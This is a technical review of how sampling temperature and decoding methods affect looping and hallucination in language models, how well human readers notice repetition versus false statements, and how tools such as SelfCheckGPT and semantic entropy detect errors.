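Reasoning models sometimes repeat an idea without repeating the exact words. The smallest OpenThinker3 model was asked to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly derived that the digits in the even positions must add up to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the digits in the other three even positions to add up to 18, which would make the last digit 0. The model detected the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake five more times. It stopped repeating this mistake when it made a different one. A check for identical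 runs of tokens can miss this kind of repetition.

A higher temperature largely removed the loops. The OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, because randomness helped them escape a loop but they had not learned which step to take next. When Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from just before a loop, raising the student's temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number with a useful insight from one to eight, compared with 32 for the teacher at T = 1.

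Training a model to reason can make it loop more. The instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and Qwen's mathematics model looped very little on the same contest, while reasoning models from their families looped a lot. Two other instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, did loop, but the corresponding reasoning models looped more. Pipis and colleagues think the difference comes from training texts in which the writer often restates facts, backtracks and starts again. They did not test base models, so the results do not show how much instruction tuning had reduced looping.

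The tests used each model's default top-k and top-p settings and no repetition penalty. For models whose defaults limit which tokens can be sampled, the results at higher temperatures therefore describe sampling from that limited set. The tests also measured whether the final answers were correct, not whether the reasoning contained false statements. A model can make a random error partway through its reasoning, correct it and still reach the right answer.

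### Multiple-choice and short-answer tests

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested whether temperature affects accuracy on exam questions. They used nine models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and had each answer every question ten times. They tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam covering subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. Its accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.403). If temperature had no effect, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 40 percent of the time.

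The other eight models took a 100-question exam, with similar results. Most became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Two percentage points on this exam is only two questions, so a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Two of the ten subjects in the larger exam did show statistically significant differences, which Renze and Guven traced to individual questions. At T = 0, GPT-3.5 tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures its answers varied more. Its average accuracy remained similar because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

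Multiple-choice exams provide little evidence about the trade-off. The model may reason before it answers, but the score depends only on the letter it chooses, so an invented fact in the reasoning does not lower the score if the letter is right. Every question also has a correct option, so the exam does not test whether a model admits that it does not know. Renze and Guven write in their introduction that higher temperatures make hallucination more likely, but their experiment did not test this.

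Temperature matters more above 1. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the smaller exam began to fall quickly beyond T = 1 and reached zero at about T = 1.6, where its text was incoherent. Such text is more like the obvious nonsense that unrestricted sampling produces than like subtle misinformation.

Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) studied this range in more detail in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*. They tested 12 open models on six abilities, including translation, summarisation and instruction following, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Instruction following hardly changed up to T = 1 and then dropped suddenly. The drop came between T = 1.0 and 1.3 for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, between 1.3 and 1.6 for those with 6 to 13 billion, and between 1.6 and 1.9 for those with 40 to 80 billion.

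A temperature that works well for a large model can ruin the output of a small one. The effect of temperature also depended on the task. Translation was best near T = 0 and suffered most from higher temperatures, while medium and large models did slightly better on counterfactual reasoning at T = 1.3 than at lower settings. In summarisation, small models' scores varied greatly with temperature, but large models' scores varied by only about 4 percent.

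Li and colleagues scored summaries by how much of the wording matched an expert's summary, and did not measure hallucination. A summary with one wrong date would score almost as well as the correct version, and an accurate summary in different words could score badly. Their results show the temperature at which text quality collapses, but a model might already invent more facts below that temperature without affecting these scores.

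*Evaluating the Impact of Temperature and Instruction Strategies on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Kabakuş, 2026) examined hallucination more directly. It tested three small models (Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-3 Mini) on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It combined different temperatures with three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the question, the second added examples, and the third told the model to say when it did not know.

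The prompt significantly affected accuracy in all three models, while temperature had comparatively little effect. Prompts with examples scored highest on word overlap with the reference answers, but still averaged only 0.19 out of 1. The instruction to say "I don't know" brought the answers closer in meaning to the reference answers but made them less precise.

Kabakuş scored the answers by their similarity to the reference answers, an indirect measure of truth because a false answer can differ from the correct one by a single "not". The finding that prompts matter more than temperature agrees with the experiments on forced answers, but this study alone provides only modest evidence for it, particularly for larger models.

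### Closed models and longer answers

Errors have little chance to accumulate when questions are short. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often strong models, including the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinate in longer answers. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines or programming. Another language model then plays the user and asks follow-up questions.

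The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, except in the programming tasks. An automatic judge then split the answers into single claims, searched the web for the cited sources and read them. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For example, a model might cite a real paper but misreport its contents. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that the judge counted as hallucinations.

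The questions were deliberately difficult, and many were about obscure facts. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was about 60 percent without web search and about 30 percent with it.

The judge was fairly reliable. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims, and the judge agreed 88 percent of the time with their consensus on whether the source supported a claim. The students agreed with each other 93 percent of the time.

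*Grounded Optimization* (2026) reports a temperature test in which GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller closed model, rewrote personal documents. When the model ran without safeguards, the researchers' software detected an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at T = 0 and 1.80 at T = 1. This decrease is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts, but it is probably due to chance, because the results varied so much between documents that the standard deviation exceeded the average at every temperature.

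With all safeguards switched on, the number of incidents rose from 3 at T = 0 to 6 at T = 1. The researchers suggest that the model follows its instructions less closely at higher temperatures. This is possible, but three more incidents are not enough to establish it.

Programming offers a clearer test, because a software package either exists or does not. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that about 22 percent of the crates, or Rust packages, that models recommended did not exist. The rate was 16 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27 percent for Claude 4 Opus.

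Temperature had only small and inconsistent effects on how often models invented Rust packages, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the models' individual rates. Earlier work had found a stronger link for Python and JavaScript. To explain why larger models did no better, the researchers suggest that the models may have seen too little Rust code. They do not apply this explanation to the temperature result, but it could also apply there, because if a model does not know the right package, its most probable answer may be as fictional as a random one.

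### Why the results differ from those on base models

No experiment compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model across temperatures while counting both loops and false statements. The closest comparison, the 2024 study of Llama 2, found that the chat version was less affected by the decoding method than the base version was. The other tests differ in several ways at once, four of which probably matter.

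One difference between the studies is the task. Ivgi and colleagues asked for 25 items, so a model that stopped repeating itself had to fill the remaining places when few true answers were left. For most of Roig's questions, the documents contained the correct answer. A model can then copy it, which makes one continuation much more probable than the rest, so changing the temperature has little effect.

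*Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a small student project, fits this explanation. It tested a system that answered nine questions about machine learning from fixed textbook passages, 30 times per question at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. The answers varied more as the temperature rose, especially for hard questions, yet their average correctness was 0.996 out of 1. This shows that answers can vary considerably without becoming false, although another language model scored them and nine questions are too few for a general conclusion.

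Answer length matters because small risks of error add up. A biography may contain dozens of names and dates, while a multiple-choice exam scores only one choice per question. Length may not be the whole explanation, however. When GPT-4.1-nano rewrote whole documents without safeguards, detected hallucinations did not rise between T = 0 and T = 1, although the results were noisy.

Training can make a model's predictions more concentrated. If a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and a tuned model gives it 0.98, sampling at T = 1 makes the base model wrong 40 percent of the time and the tuned model only 2 percent. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 kept a median of only two tokens in ten tuned models, which suggests that concentrated predictions are common. Similarly, models in Renze and Guven's exams tended to get a given question right in nearly all attempts or wrong in nearly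 all.

Concentrating probability on a few outputs limits the errors that sampling adds, but it doesn't make the model more truthful. If a tuned model gives a false answer a probability of 0.98, it will repeat that answer at almost any normal temperature, so resampling rarely exposes the error. A hallucination rate that stays flat across temperatures can therefore mean either that the model reliably gives correct answers or that it repeats the same mistakes.

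Permission to decline can change even the direction of the effect. Base models rarely decline, so a random draw that avoids repetition usually leads to a new claim. An instruction-tuned model may give a high probability to answering that the documents do not contain the information. As an invented example, suppose it can either decline or give one particular false answer:

| Group of questions | Probability of declining | Fabricated, greedy | Fabricated, T = 1 |
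|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the questions | 0.9 | 0% | 10% |
| One quarter of the questions | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |
| All questions | | 25% | 25% |

Sampling makes the model fabricate answers to some questions it would decline under greedy decoding, and decline some it would otherwise answer with a fabrication. In this example, the two effects cancel out exactly. If the probability of declining in the larger group were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the fabrication rate at T = 1 would rise to 32.5 percent; at 0.95, it would fall to about 21 percent. The same increase in temperature can thus make one model fabricate less and another more, depending on how likely training has made each one to decline.

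## What human readers notice and miss

Temperature tests measure how often a model makes false statements, but not how often readers notice them. Ivgi and colleagues worry that replacing repetition with harder-to-detect hallucinations makes models harder to supervise, but they did not test this on readers. Four experiments from 2019 to 2022 provide some evidence, but three asked readers only whether a machine had written the text.

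### Broken, machine-written or false

Noticing that a text is broken, recognising that a machine wrote it and noticing that it makes a false claim are three separate tasks. These invented cases show how the answers can differ:

| Text | Looks broken | Machine-written | Makes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats one true sentence fifty times | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model writes a fluent, accurate biography | No | Yes | No |
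| A model writes a fluent biography with a wrong birth year | No | Yes | Yes |
| A journalist gets a date wrong | No | No | Yes |

Results on whether readers can identify machine-written text are weak evidence of how many false statements they catch. A reader can correctly identify an accurate biography as machine-written without finding an error, or believe a person wrote a biography with the wrong birth year and still know the correct year.

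### Telling machine text from human text

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) asked people and software to distinguish web pages from passages by GPT-2 Large, the model Holtzman and colleagues had used. The model generated the passages with top-k sampling (k = 40), nucleus sampling (p = 0.96) or unrestricted sampling.

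Human raters first saw 16 tokens of a passage and guessed whether a person or a machine had written it. They guessed again each time the excerpt doubled in length, up to 192 tokens. Half of the passages were human-written. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were right only about half the time even after reading the full excerpt, no better than chance. University students who had first gone through ten examples together reached 71.4 percent. Their accuracy rose as they read more. When they misjudged short excerpts, they usually mistook machine text for human text.

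The software included a classifier based on BERT, a language model built to analyse text, and a much simpler program that only counted how often each word appeared. For passages of 192 tokens, the accuracies were:

| Decoding method | Students | BERT classifier | Word-counting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% | 79% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% | 60% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 71% | 79% | 59% |

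Top-k text fooled the students most often, and their accuracy scores understate the difference between methods. Half of each score comes from human-written passages, which the decoding method doesn't affect. If the students recognised those passages equally well in every comparison, the 13-point gap in accuracy between nucleus and top-k sampling means a 26-point gap in the share of machine passages they recognised. The 6-point difference between nucleus and unrestricted sampling is less certain, because the students made only 74 to 87 judgements of machine text per method. Ippolito and colleagues treat these two methods as equally hard for people to detect.

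People quickly notice the odd phrases that very unlikely words produce. Top-k sampling with k = 40 excludes most of these words and rarely loops, so its text had few visible faults. But the test did not include greedy decoding, so it cannot show how much easier it is to notice a loop than a false statement.

Two of the published passages illustrate what led students to identify a text as machine-written. One, written with nucleus sampling, described Atlanta as a hub of the nation's capital. At least two students recognised it as machine-written, but the classifier did not. Another, written with top-k sampling, claimed that the number of American art academies offering courses had risen by another 50 percent that year. At least two students took it for human writing. Most American readers know that Atlanta is not the capital, but few know how many art academies there are. The students did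 not have to judge whether either claim was true.

### Why software notices what readers miss

The classifier was best at detecting text generated with top-k sampling, which people found hardest to detect. Top-k sampling leaves out unlikely words, so it uses common ones too often. Ippolito and colleagues compared the first token of passages from each sampling method and from human writers. With top-k sampling, the 500 most common first tokens accounted for about 80 percent of the passages. The other methods and human writers used at least 1,100 different tokens to reach the same share.

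Nobody can see this imbalance in a single passage, because each common word is normal where it appears. A program trained on hundreds of thousands of passages can learn it, which explains why even simple word counts worked well on top-k text. When the model wrote without any opening text, the BERT classifier identified top-k passages with more than 80 percent accuracy after only 16 tokens. For nucleus and unrestricted sampling, its accuracy rose from about 55 percent on the shortest excerpts to about 81 percent at 192 tokens.

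The classifiers had learned the patterns of particular decoding methods. One trained on top-k text was only 44 percent accurate on text from unrestricted sampling, which is worse than guessing. The classifiers also don't check facts, so one can correctly identify a biography as machine-written from its word choices without detecting that the birth year is wrong.

### Finding where the machine takes over

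People often give a model an opening and let it continue, so a text may contain both human and machine writing. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) presents an online game in which players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time and try to stop at the first machine-written sentence. They earn five points for the exact sentence, one point less for each sentence they are late, and nothing if they stop too early.

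In a pilot with news articles, the model Grover wrote the continuations using nucleus sampling, with values of p from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 (unrestricted sampling). After the researchers removed players who failed attention checks, 1,848 answers remained. Players identified the exact sentence where the continuation began 15.8 percent of the time and stopped about two sentences late on average. Their scores showed no clear link with p. The researchers attribute this to the small sample of about 180 answers per value, so the decoding method may still matter.

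A much larger study did find a difference. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Real or Fake Text?*, collected 21,646 usable answers from university students. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, continued news articles and short stories at three values of p. In a smaller second round, they added GPT-3, a base model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. The average scores, out of five points, appear in the appendix of *Real or Fake Text?* (2022):

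| Nucleus setting | GPT-2 XL, stories | GPT-2 XL, news | GPT-3, stories | GPT-3, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (greedy decoding) | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| p = 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| p = 1 (unrestricted) | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 2.03 |

Random guessing would have earned about 1.31 points. As a check on the players, some passages switched to a different news article instead of a machine's continuation, and players earned only 2.75 points on these. They earned 2.50 points on unrestricted stories, so they seem to have found the change of author almost as noticeable as a change of article.

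The effect was less consistent in the second round. For GPT-3, unrestricted sampling was clearly easier to spot in news, but the difference in stories was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also retested GPT-2 XL, with far fewer answers. The scores for its stories were 1.37 points under greedy decoding and 1.74 under unrestricted sampling, a much smaller gap than in the first round.

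Greedy decoding often loops, but its output was hard to recognise in this study, probably because the researchers had taken two steps that removed most of the loops. They applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text. They also discarded continuations in which any sentence lacked a verb, because the model sometimes lapsed into stock prices or lists of addresses. These steps kept the game playable, but they meant that the study compared random sampling to greedy decoding without its most obvious fault. In that comparison, randomly sampled text was easier to recognise as machine-written.

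### The reasons players gave

Players who stopped at a sentence could choose a reason. Of the roughly 14,000 reasons they chose, 30 percent were that the sentence was irrelevant to what came before, 10 percent that it contradicted what the player knew about the people, events or concepts involved, and only 5 percent that it was repetitive. The figure for repetition is hard to interpret because the repetition penalty left less repetition for players to notice.

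Of these reasons, a contradiction with the player's own knowledge is the closest to noticing a false statement. Players who chose it averaged 2.26 points, compared with 2.57 for errors of common sense and 1.78 for bad grammar. But the score depends on who wrote the sentence, not on whether it was false, so a player who mistook a machine's true statement for a false one could still earn five points.

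Recipes show that readers benefit from having something to check a text against. Each recipe began with an ingredient list, so a step that added cream was suspicious if the list contained none. With GPT-2 XL at p = 0.4, players scored 2.00 on recipes, 1.79 on news and 1.65 on stories. Dugan and colleagues suggest that recipes were easier because of the ingredient list and because some steps defied common sense, such as whisking eggs before cracking them. A statement that contradicts a source should likewise be easier to catch when readers have the source in front of them than when they must rely on memory.

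### Marking what is wrong with a text

For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained and tested crowd workers, then had ten of them mark the faults in each of about 1,300 news paragraphs. The workers didn't know whether a model or a journalist had written each paragraph. They highlighted each problem, chose one of ten categories for it and explained their choice, producing nearly 42,000 marks in total.

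Four of the categories are especially relevant to the trade-off:

- "Redundant" marks repeated words or ideas.
- "Off-prompt" marks text that is unrelated to the opening sentence or contradicts it.
- "Encyclopedic" marks a statement the reader knows to be false, such as one that calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan.
- "Needs Google" marks a claim the reader would have to look up, such as whether a Dr Michael Fanning directs a certain mental health foundation.

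The workers were told not to look anything up, so the "Needs Google" label covers both true and false claims. The study does not show how many errors a search would have revealed. Human-written articles received the most "Needs Google" labels because news is full of names, dates and figures.

Dou and colleagues varied GPT-3's decoding settings, testing temperatures from 0 to 1 and nucleus values from 0.4 to 0.96. More random settings led to less redundancy and more off-prompt text. This supports the claim by Ivgi and colleagues that sampling reduces repetition, but not their claim that it increases hallucinations, because off-prompt text can still be true. Dou and colleagues report the effect of each setting separately only for these two categories, so their results do not show whether encyclopedic errors became more common. They have released the marks, so others could check.

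They also tested a frequency penalty, which subtracts from a token's score each time the token appears. Without it, greedy decoding was GPT-3's worst setting, and readers marked more of the text as faulty than they did for GPT-2 XL, which has less than a hundredth of the parameters. With the full penalty, greedy decoding became the best setting, and readers marked about the same share of its text as of human articles. More random settings produced fewer visible errors without the penalty, but more with it.

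Much of what readers disliked about greedy decoding was therefore its repetition. But a text in which readers marked few errors can still be inaccurate. One of the researchers reread a sample of the marks and judged that about 48 percent of those on GPT-3's best text pointed to real errors, compared with 9 percent of those on human articles. The two had looked equally clean only because readers marked so many errors in the human text that weren't there. The researcher relied on careful reading, and so could also have missed false claims that sounded plausible.

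### How often one reader notices a fault

Ten people read each paragraph, so Dou and colleagues could compare each reader with the other nine. The table shows the share of the others' marked text that a single reader also marked, and the share of that reader's marked text that at least one other reader also marked. Both shares count words and punctuation marks, and text counted as a match only if the readers put it in the same category.

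| Category | Share of the others' marks that one reader also made | Share of one reader's marks that others also made |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 35% | 88% |
| Off-prompt | 31% | 88% |
| Needs Google | 20% | 78% |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 51% |
| Encyclopedic | 3% | 22% |
| Common sense | 2% | 17% |

A single reader marked about a third of the redundant text that others had found, but only 3 percent of the text with encyclopedic errors. These figures are the best evidence here that false statements are harder to notice than repetition. The readers' explanations also support this. For redundancy, they often wrote only that something had already been stated, while contradictions and errors of common sense took longer to explain.

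The comparison has a serious weakness because it measures agreement between readers, not whether a statement was false, so errors that nobody noticed do not appear in the figures. Suppose each of the ten readers has an independent 3 percent chance of noticing a particular false statement. All ten will miss it about 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). If each has a 35 percent chance of noticing a repetition, all ten will miss it only about 1 percent of the time. The true gap could therefore be wider than the table shows.

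It could also be narrower. Other readers shared only 22 percent of a typical reader's encyclopedic marks, so many of those marks may have been mistakes. Readers shouldn't agree with a false alarm, so low agreement would then be weak evidence about real errors. Readers may also have noticed the same problem but categorized it differently. The study gives the claim that 100,000 astronauts live above the South Pole as an example of a common-sense error, but it could easily pass for an encyclopedic one.

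Readers noticed that a claim needed checking far more often than they recognised that one was wrong. For GPT-3 at T = 1 and p = 0.96, a typical set of 50 paragraphs, each read by ten people, received about 483 "Needs Google" marks and 14 encyclopedic ones. That is roughly one claim to look up per reading, but only about one recognised factual error per 37 readings. The other claims were not necessarily false, but readers who relied on memory could not tell which were true.

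Repetition is not always obvious either. GPT-2 Small tended to repeat words within a phrase, while GPT-3 more often kept rephrasing one idea. One paragraph, for example, kept returning to how the reader should think about productivity. Dou and colleagues note that this rephrasing is harder to isolate because each new wording slightly changes the tone. The claim that repetition is easy to detect is therefore safest for verbatim loops and weaker for other degenerate text.

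### What a direct test would need

None of these four experiments varied the decoding method and counted how many known false statements readers caught. A direct test would have one model answer the same questions with greedy decoding and with several sampling settings, without a repetition penalty. Fact-checkers would identify the false claims before readers saw the answers. Each reader would see only one answer to each question, since a second could reveal a contradiction. Some answers would need to be entirely accurate, because a reader who distrusts everything would otherwise seem to catch every error.

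The test would also have to use current chatbots, because the newest model in these experiments is GPT-3, and base models do not write like systems trained to answer questions. A chatbot may hedge a claim, which warns the reader, or cite a source. A reader who only checks that the source exists would not notice if it didn't support the claim, so the test should record whether people open the source and how long they search.

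The results should show separately whether readers notice loops more often than false statements, as Ivgi and colleagues claim, and whether false statements are harder to notice when they come from sampling than from greedy decoding. The second comparison could go either way. A random draw can produce a clumsy error, like the one about Atlanta, while an error under greedy decoding may sound more plausible because it is the model's most probable choice.

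Sampling could also leave more errors unnoticed simply by producing more of them, even if each is just as easy to spot. Suppose readers catch 20 percent of false statements under either method. If greedy decoding produces two per answer and sampling produces five, readers miss an average of 1.6 and 4 respectively. A loop may widen this gap, because someone who sees a sentence repeated ten times has reason to distrust the rest of the answer, including any false claims before the loop. The test should therefore also measure how much readers trust the answer as a whole.

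Researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgements of false statements per decoding method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent in the share that readers catch, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Several judgements by one reader, or of one statement, are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher.

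## Automatic detection of loops and hallucinations

Software can detect a loop from the text alone by looking for repetition. A false statement often looks exactly like a true one, so software needs either an outside source to check it against or evidence that the model was unsure. Random sampling can provide that evidence, because details that a model invents tend to change from one sample to the next. This is the strongest argument against the claim that sampling makes errors harder to detect.

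### Finding loops

Most loop detectors count repeated n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. One common score, Distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a text by the total number, so a text with no repeated n-grams scores 1. If a model writes a sentence of ten different words five times in a row, the 50 words form 49 neighbouring pairs, only 10 of them distinct. Distinct-2 is then 10/49, or about 0.20.

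Normal repetition varies with the type of text, so no single threshold suits every task. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured Distinct-2 for three chat models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, the models scored 0.94 to 0.97 on news summaries but only 0.79 to 0.89 on computer code. Code normally contains more repetition, so a threshold chosen for news would wrongly flag some of it. The right threshold also depends on length, because common pairs such as "of the" recur more often in a longer text.

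A detector can instead measure how far a text can be compressed. Programs that create ZIP files replace a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier copy. A 60-character sentence written fifty times shrinks from 3,000 characters to roughly a hundred, because the program stores the sentence only once. Ordinary prose shrinks far less. Compression finds repeated passages of any length, so nobody has to choose n in advance. Whisper uses such a check when it transcribes speech.

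Both methods take little compute and can run while the model is still writing, so a system can stop a loop early. They work less well on degenerate text that repeats an idea in new words. The small reasoning model that made the same counting mistake six times is a difficult case because its wording could change with each attempt. Detecting this kind of repetition requires comparing meanings, which also causes more false alarms.

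### Checking facts or measuring doubt

A fact-checking program checks claims against a source such as Wikipedia or the web. Its verdicts depend on the source and on how well the program interprets it. The automatic checker of Massarelli and colleagues missed most false statements, while the verdicts of the judge in *HalluHard*, which could search the web, usually matched those of human checkers. A program also cannot settle a claim that its source does not cover.

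The other approach needs no source. It looks for signs of uncertainty, starting with the probabilities the model gave the tokens it wrote. If these were low, the answer may be a guess. However, a correct answer in unusual wording also has a low probability, and a loop can hide a guess by raising the average. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence with an average probability of 0.5 per token, then copies it nine times at 0.99 per token. The average (geometric mean) over all 100 tokens is about 0.92, although the original sentence still averages 0.5.

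Hashimoto and colleagues suspected that repetition distorts uncertainty estimates in this way. They compared several decoding methods that make no random draws, including contrastive search, which discourages repetition. For each method, they measured how much the average quality of the answers improved when they rejected the least probable ones first. A score of 100 means that the probabilities rank the answers perfectly by quality. Across the three models, contrastive search scored 21.6 to 31.4, and greedy decoding scored 21.0 to 30.5.

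Hashimoto and colleagues found an advantage of at most one point for each model, which is weak support for their explanation. On one of the models, beam search did much worse than greedy decoding, scoring 14.0 against 23.6. On code, nearly every combination of model and decoding method scored below zero, meaning that answers with higher probabilities tended to be worse. Probabilities from a single answer are thus a poor guide for some tasks.

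### Comparing an answer with other draws

When a model has not learned a fact, it often spreads probability over many candidate answers. If 20 names are equally likely, two random draws match 5 percent of the time. If the model gives one name a probability of 0.98, they match about 96 percent of the time. Differences between draws can therefore reveal a guess, even if each answer is worded confidently.

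SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this difference. After a model answers a prompt, the method draws further answers to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original answer with them. A sentence receives a low hallucination score if the new answers support it and a high one if they contradict or omit its content. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works with closed models whose probabilities are not available. According to *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026), it typically needs about ten answers.

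There are several ways to compare the answers. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a recent framework built on the same idea, includes a module that counts words. It pools the original answer with the new draws and estimates how probable each word is:

probability of a word = (its count + 1) / (number of words in the pool + number of different words)

In an invented example, an original biography and ten further draws contain 200 words in total, 50 of them distinct. If a birth year appears once in each of the 11 texts, its estimated probability is 12/250, or 0.048. A year that appears only once, in the original, gets 2/250, or 0.008, so it looks more suspicious. The module also pools words with very similar meanings. But word counts don't capture how the words fit together, so they could miss a sentence that swaps a person's birthplace and workplace.

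SelfCheckGPT still does well in some recent comparisons. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested it on short answers from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The study measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector reaches 1. On one set of questions, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the probability of the whole answer.

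SelfCheckGPT was much less reliable at estimating the chance that a particular answer was correct. In the same test, its confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points. Its confidence scores can help users decide which answers to check first, but a score of 80 percent does not mean that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being correct.

### Semantic entropy

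A simple count of different answers overstates doubt, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as two answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring the variation in meaning instead. Their method, published in *Nature*, has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
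2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability p. The entropy is then

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone asks a model for the year of an event, and nine of ten answers mean 1912 while one means 1921. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the ten answers are split 4-3-2-1 among four different years, the same formula gives about 1.28.

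| How ten answers are split | Semantic entropy | Equally common answers with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| 9-1 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| 4-3-2-1 | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| All different | 2.30 | 10 |

A system with a threshold of 1 would accept the 9-1 question and flag the 4-3-2-1 question, but it would not check whether 1912 is correct. Ten draws also give only a rough estimate. If the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.9, all ten answers will be 1912 about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

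Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with the random draw. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Their definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training text.

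Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five sets of questions and six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Entropy based on exact wording averaged 0.691, and asking the model to judge whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity averaged 0.687 and did worse on types of question missing from its training data. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage when a system receives new kinds of question.

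A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 still makes many mistakes. For example, if 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong, such a detector might flag 70 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the correct ones. It would catch 210 errors and miss 90, but it would also flag 175 correct answers, which would make up nearly half of its warnings.

Some false alarms come from how the method groups answers. Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in some draws and "1 October 1998" in others. The year does not imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation, even though they agree for someone who wants only the year.

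Longer texts are harder to compare, because two accurate biographies may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that it might answer, such as where the person was born. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, but it takes a lot of computation for a long text because every claim requires several new answers.

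Semantic entropy has become a standard baseline for new detectors. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* proposes another way to measure variation in meaning and describes confabulation similarly.

### How the sampling settings affect detection

Detection from repeated draws fails at T = 0, because ten draws give identical answers, whose entropy is always zero. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) warns that such methods should not be expected to work at very low temperatures either. Lower temperatures make the draws agree more often. If the model gives two possible one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, T = 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01. All ten draws then agree 88 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent at T = 1.

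Once the sampled answers vary enough, the exact temperature seems to matter less. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested semantic entropy on clinical questions at T = 0.6 and T = 1 and found little difference in how well it separated right from wrong answers. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, however, accuracy and the reliability of the uncertainty estimates both declined at T = 1.

For models that answer questions about images, *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found the best results at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.0. Sampling more answers also helped, with the largest gains between 5 and about 15 to 20 answers. Beyond that, each extra answer took just as much compute but added little information.

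Higher temperatures could also add variation unrelated to missing knowledge. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) makes this argument, but its temperature test offers limited support. The study sampled five completions at each step of a model's reasoning and checked whether the uncertainty changed steadily from step to step. Answers with steady changes were correct more often, by 23 percentage points at T = 0.3, 17 at T = 0.5, 22 at T = 0.7 and 14 at T = 1. With only 300 questions per setting, chance could explain much of the variation between temperatures.

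*TokUR* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because several continuations are acceptable. When a small Llama model answered mathematics problems, a higher temperature clearly raised the estimated aleatoric uncertainty but hardly changed the estimated epistemic uncertainty. The method detected errors about equally well at every temperature tested, which suggests that some methods can ignore much of the variation that temperature adds.

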